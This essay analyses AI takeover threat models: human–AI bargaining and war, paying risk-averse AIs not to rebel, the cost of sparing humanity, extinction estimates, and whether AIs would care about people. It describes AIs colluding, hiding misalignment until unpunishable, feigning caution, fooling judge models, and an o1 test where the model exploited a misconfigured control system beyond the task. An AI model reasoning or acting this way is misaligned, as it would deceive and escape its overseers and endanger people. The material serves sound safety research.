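A deal is still possible when the sides are very unequal. If the AIs had a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 76% from the same war and humans could expect 4%. Both sides would do better with any deal that gave humans between 4% and 24%. But if the AIs were almost certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, the range of possible deals would almost disappear.

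The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks that while power is spread among many AIs, compromise will usually be a better choice for them than attempting a takeover, because an attempt might fail or somebody might expose it before it began. AIs could get much richer than humans by selling their work, and by then humans would hardly threaten them. Barnett compares the fear that such AIs would need to get rid of humans to the idea that Jeff Bezos has to rob minimum-wage workers because they threaten his power.

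Barnett also thinks that AIs would want to protect property rights, including those of humans. Newer systems will eventually make each AI obsolete, so an AI that helped to seize human wealth might reasonably wonder whether its own wealth would be taken next. Societies that respect the savings of people over 80 may do so partly for this reason. He makes an exception for a single AI with vastly more power than the rest of the world combined.

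*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that many of the older arguments for AI risk assume AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI's choice becomes much more complicated.

Barnett's critics reply that laws restrain an AI only while breaking them is risky. It could behave well for years, collecting money and trust, and then break the law once nobody could punish it. AIs could also collude, and if they could defeat humans together, they might prefer to divide everything among themselves. Barnett doubts that AIs with different goals would naturally unite against humans. Whether they would unite depends on what bargains they could make with each other.

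Another critic pointed out that much weaker groups with valuable resources have often done badly even when their stronger neighbours were divided. For example, European powers fought each other over North America for more than a century while taking land from the people who already lived there. This seems to me the best reply to Barnett, because it applies even if AIs don't form a single conspiracy. It still assumes that they care little about humans and find that the rules protecting AIs work without including humans.

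Even if Barnett is right, humans might end up with a tiny share of the world's wealth and no real say in its future. He objects to calling this a catastrophe if everyone becomes far richer. Some of his critics think losing control of most of the universe would be about as bad as a violent takeover.

### Why a good deal might still fail

Humans fight wars despite the destruction they cause, and *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) examines why humans and AIs might be especially bad at avoiding one. One reason is that they may disagree about who would win. Suppose, as before, that a war would destroy 20% of all resources. The AIs think they have a 70% chance of winning, so they want at least 56% of the total. Humans put their own chances at 60% and want at least 48%. These demands add up to 104%, so no deal can satisfy both. Mistakes like this are fairly likely when AI capabilities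 are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before.

Another reason is that power may shift quickly. Suppose humans have a 90% chance of winning a war this year, but the AIs will have a 90% chance next year. Attacking now gives humans an expected 72%. If they wait, the AIs will be able to demand at least 72%, which leaves humans with 28% or less. The AIs could promise to be generous next year, but humans would have no way to enforce the promise. Political scientists call this the Thucydides trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power.

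Humans and AIs may also struggle to limit a war once it has started. Human armies sometimes agree to spare civilians or stay behind a river because both sides have civilians and territory, but AIs may have neither. Goldstein suggests giving AIs some territory, which would make the two sides more alike, and capping increases in their capabilities. The cap would probably help more, since it would slow the shift in power that makes waiting dangerous.

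### Paying an AI not to rebel

Humans could also try to build AIs that are easier to buy off. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes training AIs to prefer a small, safe gain to a large, risky one. The group hopes a misaligned AI would then accept a modest wage instead of gambling on a takeover.

A risk-neutral AI would be very expensive. If it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe and complete trust in our promises, it would want more than half the universe to cooperate. Forethought instead imagines an AI that values wealth of w dollars at

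u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

For this AI, having nothing is worth 0, $100 is worth 0.63, $394 is worth 0.98, and the whole universe is worth almost exactly 1. It would gain very little from anything beyond the first few hundred dollars.

Suppose that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that failure leaves the AI with nothing. Rebelling is then worth 0.5. Humans offer x dollars for cooperation, but the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. The offer is just good enough when

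0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) = 0.5

which gives

e^(−0.01x) = 1/51, so x = 100 ln 51 ≈ 393.

An offer of about $394 is therefore enough. More generally, if the AI has a chance p of winning and a chance q of getting paid, the price is 100 ln(q/(q − p)) dollars. A risk-neutral AI would instead want a share p/q of the universe.

| Chance of winning | Chance of getting paid | Price for the risk-averse AI | Price for a risk-neutral AI |
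|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 | 11% of the universe |
| 50% | 90% | $81 | 56% of the universe |
| 50% | 51% | $393 | 98% of the universe |
| 89% | 90% | $450 | 99% of the universe |
| 95% | 90% | No deal | No deal |

A risk-averse AI would accept a much smaller offer than a risk-neutral one, but risk aversion doesn't make a deal possible where it otherwise wouldn't be. Either kind of AI will refuse any offer if it thinks it is more likely to win a conflict than to receive what humans promised.

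Forethought calculates that $394 today equals a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future money at 10% a year. That assumes the wage never stops, but AI companies often replace their models within a year or so. A year of wages would be worth less than $40, far too little in this example. The company would have to keep paying after the model's retirement or pay a lump sum, which Forethought also considers for some tasks.

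The price also depends on how risk-averse the AI is. If 0.01 in the formula became 0.000001, the necessary offer would rise to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks this could still be worth paying, because a day of superintelligent work should be worth much more than $1,000. But if a million copies were running and each cared only about its own pay, the total would be about $1 billion a day.

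An AI that is far too risk-averse might try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of accepting a 51% chance of $394.

The AI would also have to trust the offer. Developers control most of what an AI sees, and they and their users may make many fake offers while testing it. Forethought recommends actually paying AIs, building a public record of doing so, and perhaps setting up a charitable trust to honour their reasonable requests. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs, argues that the infrastructure for such deals doesn't exist yet.

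It is also unclear whether the training would work when it mattered. Developers can test an AI's choices between small sums of money, but they can't safely give it a real chance to take over the world. Forethought reports early experiments in which language models that learned caution at low stakes kept much of it when asked about astronomically high stakes. This is encouraging, but an AI might answer a question about a huge gamble differently from how it would act if it could take one. A misaligned AI that already wanted vast resources might also pretend to be cautious until it had a real chance to get them.

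Payment is least useful against the most powerful systems. An AI with a 99.9% chance of winning would need to be even surer that humans would pay, and Forethought accepts that such an AI might choose rebellion whatever humans offered. Forethought would rather make deals earlier, with systems that still seriously doubt they would win. Those systems could reveal that they were misaligned in return for a payment, or help with the research needed to make later systems safe. This would work only if AIs stayed at that stage long enough for people to make the deals and use the results.

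## How much would it cost to spare humanity, and would a tiny motive be enough?

Offers and threats stop working once an AI is almost certain to win a conflict. But by then, keeping humans alive would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources, so even a very weak wish to spare them might be enough.

In his 2023 exchange with Nate Soares, Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and Christiano thought humanity would willingly spend much more than that on many minor causes, such as treating fictional characters well.

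In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure. He expects that keeping people physically alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He thinks this would reduce the resources that AIs could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

### Why delay costs more than material

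It may seem odd to measure the cost of human survival in weeks instead of land or energy. The reason is that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal leaving Earth today can never reach anything that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. If the signal leaves a year later, it gets about one light year less far. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the share of space lost in a year is roughly

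3 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 / 5,500,000,000.

Ord's earlier book, *The precipice* (2020), puts the loss at about one part in five billion for each year of delay. At that rate, a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion, and Christiano's range would correspond to delays of two days to five years.

An AI would lose much less by leaving humans material than by waiting. Suppose there are 20 billion reachable galaxies with 100 billion stars each. The AI would lose about 33 billion stars by waiting a month, but only one by leaving humans the whole solar system forever.

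These figures are based on the standard view that the expansion of the universe will keep speeding up, which Ord does not treat as settled. They also apply only to an AI that wants to spread through the universe. An AI that only wanted the solar system would lose no galaxies by waiting, but Earth would be a much larger share of what it could have. Earth contains about 0.2% of the planets' mass, far more than a billionth.

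### Three ways to keep people alive

Greenblatt considers three ways an AI could spare humanity. It could preserve the Earth as a place to live, or it could put people in shelters and use the rest of the planet for other purposes. It could also keep people only as uploads, which are scans of their brains running as computer programs.

| Option | What happens to people | Likely delay | Approximate cost, as a share of reachable resources |
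|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve Earth | They stay on a habitable planet | Probably under a year | At most 1 in 5 billion |
| Shelter their bodies | They live in shelters, perhaps while the oceans boil | Probably under a month | At most 1 in 60 billion |
| Keep uploads | They live on as software, if at all | About two days | 1 in a trillion |

The first two costs in the table combine Greenblatt's delays with Ord's figure. For uploads, Greenblatt gives the cost, and the two-day delay is derived from it. That delay looks optimistic, because the AI would have to find and scan about 8 billion people. Greenblatt said in the discussion under his post that rounding people up for scanning might take about as long as moving them into shelters.

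He suggests the AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make the shelters. It would then pause to move people inside before it resumed building.

The options that take fewer resources are also the ones fewer people would regard as survival. Greenblatt himself counts an upload as a death if the person did not agree to it and would not accept it on reflection. An AI with a very weak motive might choose whichever option satisfied it with the fewest resources, so a wish to "keep humans alive" could lead to something most humans would hate. None of the three options would give people back any say in what happened.

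### Why being cheap is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that sparing Earth would take few resources, but he doesn't think this gives an AI any reason to do it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he replies to people who want AI development to go faster and argue that the solar system is big enough for everyone.

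Imagine that an AI has surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and we ask it to leave a gap for Earth. The share of sunlight it would give up is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere the size of Earth's orbit. With an Earth radius of 6.4 million metres and a distance to the Sun of 150 billion metres, this is

(6.4 × 10^6)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10.

The French billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, and the same share of that is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he almost certainly won't. He also wouldn't pay you $77 for a biscuit, even if it were worth more than that to him, if he could buy one for less elsewhere.

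Several people objected to the comparison in the comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong. One pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million, or 0.1% of his wealth, to charity. That is more than a million times the share Earth would need. Another replied that he gave it to causes he had chosen, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and that an AI could choose to care about a great many other things.

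A third commenter thought a pension would be a better comparison. Suppose you own a company that makes $77 a year. Arnault takes it by force and expands it until it makes $170 billion a year, and you ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. Most people in his position would probably agree. We would likewise be asking an AI to let us keep something we already had, and it would know exactly who we were.

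The pension is the fairer comparison, but it works only because most people feel some sympathy for a person they have ruined. Yudkowsky says the claim that Arnault could spend $77 on something if he wanted to depends almost entirely on the words "if he wanted to". He also points out that an AI that cared about us wouldn't need a large solar system. Human bodies use 0.8 terawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

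Yudkowsky and Greenblatt therefore both think that sparing humans would take few of an AI's resources, and that an AI with all the power and no reason to spare them would kill them. They disagree about how likely such an AI is to have a reason, whether because it cares slightly about humans or because somebody else would give it something in return for keeping them alive.

The sunlight figure also leaves out some of the resources needed to spare humanity. One commenter thought Earth might receive about as much infrared from the collectors as it receives in sunlight, which would be as deadly as 12 to 13 doublings of industry on the ground. The AI would have to direct the infrared elsewhere or shield the planet from it, which would probably still take only a small share of its resources.

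Timing matters more. An AI would not have to give up any sunlight until it had built most of its collectors, and by then it would be extremely rich. But it would have to protect people from its industry much earlier, when it had far less to spare.

### Would an AI bother to take the last billionth?

Yudkowsky's argument holds only if at least one AI wants nearly all the sunlight. An AI that wanted only a few gigawatts would leave Earth alone even if it cared nothing for people.

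He thinks companies will keep building AIs until they have a more ambitious one. If OpenAI made an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks training AIs on hard problems makes them persistent. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and find a secret piece of text. The program had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text.

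One commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* gave HexHex, an AI that plays the board game Hex, as an example of the opposite behaviour. Its developers trained it only to maximise its chance of winning, and once it was sure to win, it stopped trying to win quickly. Penalising slow wins either made no difference or made it play worse. So an AI that is persistent while the result is in doubt can become careless once the result is certain.

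This is some evidence that a superintelligence might not bother to collect the last billionth of anything. But that would help people only if every powerful AI was like this, or if the easygoing ones restrained the others. Yudkowsky adds that a lazy AI might build a more energetic one to do its work, since that could take the least effort.

### A small share or a small amount?

An AI that "cares a little" about humans might be willing to spend a small share of whatever it had on keeping them alive. Or it might put a fixed value on human lives, and if it could own billions of galaxies, that value could be tiny next to what it would gain by expanding sooner.

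A commenter on Greenblatt's post gives an example of the second kind. The AI loses 1 point for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use. Killing 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points, the same as giving up 8 million stars, so it would leave us the solar system. The commenter suggests that it would also slow down its expansion for us, but it would accept a delay of only about ten minutes. With 20 billion reachable galaxies, a month's delay would lose it about 33 billion stars, which are worth more than 4,000 times as many points as it would lose by killing everyone.

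Greenblatt has the first kind of caring in mind. In reply to a similar objection, he said he meant an AI that would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources even after learning how much it had. He thinks people often care about things in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

That seems right about people, but it makes "tiny motive" a slightly misleading name. If an AI gives up a third of a galaxy to avoid killing us, its motive is tiny compared with everything else it wants, but it values our lives at tens of billions of stars. This looks more like a reluctance to kill than a mild preference for having humans around. An AI that only preferred a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them would probably choose the extra stars over us.

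### When a tiny motive fails

Even an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources to save people might not save them. Greenblatt puts the chance of this at about 20% and describes several ways it could happen.

The AI might be impatient. If it discounts the future at 10% a year, it loses about 0.8% of everything it values from a month's delay, nearly 500 million times as much as a perfectly patient AI would lose. Greenblatt's rough threshold is a loss of one part in a million from a month's delay. An AI with a discount rate above about 0.0012% a year would exceed that, so the argument works only if the AI is far more patient than any human investor. But a very impatient AI would also gain less from a takeover that took years, and might prefer to make a deal with humans.

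Competition between AIs could mean that even patient ones lose a lot by delaying. Suppose two AIs each control half of the world's industry and double it every year. If one pauses for a month to protect people while the other keeps growing, its share falls from 50% to about 48.6%, nearly 3% less than it would have had. That loss is over a billion times what an AI with no rivals would lose from a month's delay. If industry doubled every month, the share of the AI that paused would fall to a third. The two AIs could avoid this by pausing together, but each would have to trust the other or be able to check that it had paused.

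The AI might also never get around to sparing humanity. People and organisations are bad at doing things they care about only slightly, even when those things need few resources, because each one takes attention and planning. Most people would probably pay a cent to save a rare beetle, but hardly anyone has arranged to do so. Greenblatt thinks it is plausible but unlikely that a superintelligence would have this problem, and an AI already reorganising a whole planet might find it easier to add one more task.

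Finally, a tiny motive gives very little protection while the AI is still fighting for power. Suppose it values human survival at a billionth of everything it could gain, and killing most people would raise its chance of winning from 90% to 90.0001%. That increase is worth a millionth of everything it could gain, a thousand times the value it places on human survival. Greenblatt agrees that small motives would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, and the same problem would arise in the wars between AIs that worried Christiano most.

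### How Greenblatt estimates the number of deaths

Greenblatt uses these considerations to estimate what would happen if misaligned AIs took over. The inputs are his own judgements, and he calls the post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. The calculation is still useful because it shows which judgements most affect the result.

He first asks whether the AIs' industry would kill people:

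1. He puts the chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85%.
2. He puts the chance that a small motive isn't enough at about 20%. The chance that AIs have a motive and that it works is then 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, which he rounds to 70%.
3. He gives a 30% chance that AIs have a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of their resources. This would usually overcome the problems in step 2, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. The result rises to 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%.
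4. AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which raises the chance that most people survive their industry to about 75%.

That leaves a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He then adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, and about 30% of people die on average |
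| AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industry does not cause extinction | 25% of people die on average |

If the three causes are independent, the chance that humanity avoids extinction is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%. The chance of extinction is then about 22%, and Greenblatt's own total is about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore

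0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half. This is an average over very different outcomes, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity would die in a typical takeover.

The number of deaths in the takeover itself is particularly uncertain. Greenblatt thinks it could kill most people or almost nobody. Weaker AIs would have more reason to kill, and failed takeover attempts by other AIs could cause many deaths. But an AI might want to keep human allies for a while, and people who seize power in coups usually kill only a small share of the population. One commenter worried that an AI might start a nuclear war to weaken humanity. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear war would probably kill less than a quarter of people.

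### What if AIs probably wouldn't care?

The result depends heavily on the 85% figure. The commenter who gave the points example put the chance that AIs would have even a small motive to spare humanity at 10–15% at most, mostly because of possible future trade with aliens.

Suppose there is a 12.5% chance that AIs have a small motive to spare humanity. If such a motive has a 20% chance of failing, as Greenblatt assumes, the chance that AIs have one and it works is 10%, which leaves a 90% chance of mass death. Greenblatt's allowance for AIs that don't want to expand quickly reduced the chance of mass death by about a tenth. A similar allowance here would reduce it from 90% to about 81%.

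Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of mass death from industry, and 15 of those 25 percentage points are extinction. If the same proportion of the 81 points were extinction, the chance of extinction from industry would be about 49%, and the other two causes would bring the total to about 53%. But the proportion should probably be higher, because Greenblatt agrees that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill everyone. If all 81 points were extinction, the total would be about 83%.

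So replacing one number changes the chance of extinction from about a quarter to somewhere between a half and five-sixths. If we instead keep the 85% but double the chance that a small motive fails, from 15% to 30%, the chance that AIs have a motive and it works falls only from 72% to about 60%. Working out whether AIs would have any motive to spare us therefore seems more important than refining the cost estimates. In 2023, Christiano thought someone might reasonably put the chance that AIs would care slightly about humans as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

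### How likely is a takeover in the first place?

All these estimates assume that a takeover happens. In a separate 2023 post, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that one would kill most humans at 11%. This implies that about half of takeovers would kill most people, which matches what he told Soares. He warned that his percentages have only half a significant figure.

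His view of the risk, especially its timing, has changed a lot since then. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (September 2026), Christiano estimated a 4% risk of permanently losing control of AI over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He wrote that if this happened, "most people could die".

Two months later, he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He called it "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible, and thought the risk would remain very high even if governments slowed it down, as he hoped they would (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). The following week, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was nearer to 10% than 1%, and that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed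 down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

The gap between 15% and even odds is partly due to different conditions, since the September figure already accounts for the chance that people slow development down. The one-year figures are easier to compare, and they more than doubled in about two months.

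In Toronto, Christiano said it was reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if humans couldn't keep their environment habitable. He did not give a new estimate of how many takeovers would be deadly. If half of takeovers would still kill most people, a 50% chance of takeover means about a 25% chance that most people die in one. If only a quarter would, that falls to 12.5%, but the chance that humans lose control is still 50%.

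## Would advanced AI systems care about humans slightly, or come to dislike them?

Ryan Greenblatt's estimates depend heavily on whether AIs would have any reason to spare humanity. The simplest reason would be that they cared about people a little. Paul Christiano has made probably the strongest case for expecting them to, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have made the best-known case against.

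### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano made his case in a long exchange with Soares in 2023. He used "kindness" to mean giving some weight to what weaker beings want, even if they can do nothing in return. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of any weak creatures that existed. An AI a millionth as kind would still spend a trillionth. He found it strange to be confident that AIs would be even less kind than that, because humans were the only highly intelligent minds we had been able to observe.

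He also argued that evolution and training both produce messy collections of preferences, and that a messier mind has more chances to be kind. Suppose an AI ends up with 1,000 independent preferences, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of including some concern for people. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If each chance is only one in a million, the total is about 0.1%. So messiness helps only if minds pick up concern for people fairly often. Christiano thinks they could, because humans are so prominent in training. Developers train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and then reward the AIs for treating people well.

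Christiano responds to the objection that this is just bias, because kind creatures like to think that kindness is common. He says any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether it would be kind to them, even if they weren't kind themselves. The objection would be a good one against expecting AIs to like art, since we only ask about art because we happen to like it.

Yudkowsky traces human kindness to about ten accidents of our history, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to predict each other. He concludes that an AI with a different history would almost certainly not be kind. Christiano replies that if ten separate accidents all made humans kinder, kindness can't be very hard to produce, and other histories probably contain other accidents that produce it. This is a good reply if the ten causes are separate, but it is weaker if most of them come from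 living in small groups of near-equals, because they are then more like one cause.

Competition between AIs could also remove kindness, but Greenblatt argues that a small amount would survive. An AI that mostly wanted long-term power could do everything that an AI that wanted only power would do and still be slightly kind, at least outside an all-out industrial race. Another user objected that long-term planners often die out because they neglect short-term survival. Greenblatt replied that a clever AI could see this problem and deal with it.

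Christiano accepts one argument of this kind. Evolution shaped humans while we were too stupid to work out when kindness was useful, whereas developers keep training AIs as they get smarter. If the training included enough cases in which being kind was a serious handicap, he would expect kindness to disappear eventually.

Our treatment of endangered species shows what slight care can look like. Most people rarely think about rare frogs, but many societies pay for reserves and breeding programmes. But as one commenter pointed out, we often do a lot to preserve a species and almost nothing to give its individual members what they want. An AI with the same attitude might be satisfied with keeping a few thousand humans in a well-run enclosure.

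### Would care for sentient life include us?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks developers should aim for an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", meaning anything that can feel. He said in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that this may be easier to build than an AI that cares only about humans, because the AI will be sentient itself. Humans have some empathy for animals, and he suspects this is because we model others with the same brain circuits we use to model ourselves, since that is the most efficient way to do it. An AI might develop empathy for the same reason.

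Patel replied that most sentient beings would then be AIs. He said there could be trillions of them and eventually quadrillions, so care for sentient life might be a poor goal for anyone who wanted humans to stay in control. Sutskever agreed that it might not be the best criterion, but thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider.

Patel's numbers are less of a problem for human survival. With a quadrillion AIs and 8 billion people, humans would be about eight in every million sentient beings. A billionth of an AI's resources would probably keep humans alive, and an AI that gave each being an equal share would give humans thousands of times more than that.

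An AI that wanted as much happy sentient life as possible would be more dangerous. Humanity uses about 2,500 watts per person. If a happy digital mind needed 10 watts, the AI could run 250 of them on the energy that now supports one human, so its concern for sentient life would give it a reason to replace us. Sutskever similarly said that if a sufficiently powerful system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal like this one, "we might not like the results", and he would like some cap on the power of the strongest systems.

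The argument about shared circuits is also weaker than it looks. Nobody knows whether AIs will be sentient, and even an AI that used the same circuits to model us and itself might understand our feelings very well without wanting to help us, as a good con artist does.

### Why partly human values might not be enough

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer, "Not in the way that matters."

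They object to treating kindness as a single scale. An AI that behaves nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, and it won't necessarily set aside a respectable share of the universe for us. It might have many human values and still lack an important one. They imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty, which might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect anyone to get that close to human values, but the example shows why having most of our values is different from having all of them with a low weight.

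An AI's other preferences could also change how it acted on its care for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even people who love nature might get rid of parasites that eat animals alive, or at least give the victims an anaesthetic. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change us too, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt we would like the result.

Even if an AI had no other preferences, a wish for "free people getting what they want" could mean many things. The table gives Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, offered as illustrations, not predictions. The middle column gives a rough judgement about human survival.

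| What the AI does | Do people survive? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grants any wish that fits a small budget | Probably not | Somebody wishes for humanity's destruction |
| Keeps people apart and grants them limited wishes | Yes | All but the most careful ruin their minds or lives |
| Satisfies every desire people have now | Yes | Spite and vengeance fill the world with cruelty |
| Governs by the values of the 2020s | Yes | People can never outgrow them |
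| Lets people change, but steers how | At first | They become what the AI prefers |
| Counts nearly all animals as people | Unclear | It builds a paradise for nematode worms |
| Uploads everyone and leaves them alone | As software | Whoever masters the system first rules forever |

If only one kind of concern in a hundred leads to something people would want, the chance for each preference in the earlier example falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The chance that an AI has at least one such preference falls from 63% to about 1%.

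But people survive in some form in most of the cases in the table, so the argument is much stronger against a good future than against survival, and Christiano's claim was mostly about survival. Yudkowsky and Soares have a separate reason to expect extinction. They don't think AIs will pick up this sort of preference at all. Humans adopt many odd concerns from the people around them, but Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal past.

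They think developers could, in principle, make an AI pursue whatever humans are trying to achieve, without listing every human value. But they don't believe anyone can do this reliably with current methods, especially in a race.

### Would training make an AI ruthless?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns in a brain-like way, expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he describes a system that would lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefited it, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died.

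Byrnes argues that an AI that founded companies or invented new sciences would have to find the few actions that worked among a vast number that didn't. He thinks it could do this in practice only by imitating skilled humans or by searching for whatever actions would achieve its goals. He calls the second method consequentialism. Planning algorithms search this way, and so does reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a reward when they turn out well.

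An AI that imitates people copies their restraint along with their skills. Searching for actions that achieve an objective removes that restraint, and can lead to extreme behavior even when the objective sounds harmless. If the objective is to make a person happy, the AI may try to make this as certain as possible, perhaps by drugging the person by force. If the objective penalizes lying, the AI may learn only that getting caught is bad.

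Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their abilities from imitation, which is why they mostly aren't ruthless. He asks us to imagine millions of them in a sealed box for thousands of years, inventing one new science after another. They would have nobody to imitate, so they would need another way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks they would have to judge the ideas by results. Over the centuries, the influence of the original human text would fade.

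He doubted that language models could ever do this, but his conclusion doesn't depend on that. If they can't, he expects developers to replace them with a kind of AI that can. If they can, he thinks they will have become ruthless along the way. The second possibility matters more now than when he wrote, because language models have since gone further beyond what people already knew.

Commenters replying to Byrnes questioned whether the influence of human text would fade. One thought AIs based on language models had a better than even chance of staying nice. Developers could keep repeating character training, which teaches a model to act like the good character in a written description. The AI's values would also influence what it learned, just as someone who becomes a doctor to help people usually gets better at treating patients, not at defrauding them.

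Byrnes finds repeated character training interesting but doesn't expect it to work. The training relies on human text, in which people who say they will be honest usually are. If everyone who promised honesty in writing had then lied, the same training would produce a liar. A model that had drifted far from human text might no longer connect descriptions of honesty with honest behaviour. Developers could instead use a separate AI to judge the model's behaviour, but Byrnes thinks strong training would teach the model to fool the judge, while weak training wouldn't stop the drift.

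Human evolution is a possible counterexample to Byrnes's view, because it also selected for results and still made people who love their friends. Byrnes thinks a ruthless person who only wanted lots of grandchildren should do at least as well as a loving one, since the ruthless person could copy any loving behaviour that helped. He says evolution didn't make people like that because it couldn't build such a precise desire into the brain and humans aren't clever enough to pursue it well, but neither limit would protect us from a superintelligence.

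But the same reasoning supports Greenblatt. If a ruthless system can act kindly whenever that works, a system that is one-trillionth kind can act ruthlessly whenever that works, so training would do little to favour one over the other. Byrnes gives a good reason to doubt that the pleasant manners of today's models would last, but a less convincing reason to expect that AI would not care about humans at all. Even some care would not be reassuring if the AI expressed it by drugging people.

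### Does an AI have to care in exactly the right way?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book in late 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He accepts that if a superintelligence reshaped the world around slightly wrong values, the result would probably be close to worthless for humans. But he thinks an AI with strange values could still be safe if it refused to seize power.

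He imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI isn't necessarily dangerous. Two people can disagree about what honesty requires in far-fetched situations, and we may still trust both of them in the situations that arise. Similarly, image-recognition software doesn't classify cats quite as we do, and it can misclassify carefully altered pictures, but it still recognises most new pictures of cats. It would need to match our idea of a cat much more closely to produce the most catlike picture possible.

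Carlsmith also thinks AIs have an advantage over humans here. Evolution couldn't have made our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they didn't know what genes were. Language models, however, learn what honesty and harm mean early in training, before developers try to make them honest and harmless. This probably makes honesty easier to teach, though knowing what honesty means doesn't make a model want to be honest.

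If he is right, a reluctance to kill people could be more useful than a wish for them to flourish. It might keep us alive, although it wouldn't give us a good future. It avoids most of the problems in the table because it doesn't require the AI to know what a good human life is.

An AI with a rule against killing might still break the rule or find a way around it. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 points and failure at nothing, and loses 60 points if it breaks the rule by trying. With a 50% chance of success, it obeys the rule because the expected gain of 50 points is smaller than the penalty, but with a 90% chance the expected gain rises to 90 and it breaks the rule. Developers could make the penalty enormous, but Carlsmith worries that the AI would then be too afraid of breaking the rule to be useful. An AI could also get around the rule, for example by deciding that it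 hasn't killed people who die in the heat from its factories.

These weaknesses matter most when an AI has many easy ways to take over, so Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability. He still thinks relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives "seems extremely dangerous", and wants researchers to use earlier AIs to find something better.

### How might an AI come to dislike people?

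Humans are so prominent in training that an AI could end up with strong preferences about them that are unrelated to kindness. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. Such an AI wouldn't hate anyone, but rewiring people this way would be about as bad as killing them.

An AI could also learn resentment and cruelty from human writing. During Christiano's exchange with Soares, another participant asked why an AI that was one trillionth kind couldn't also be one trillionth fond of watching its enemies suffer. The earlier calculation applies equally to cruelty. Developers reward kindness and discourage cruelty, so kindness is probably more likely, but a messy mind could easily contain some of both.

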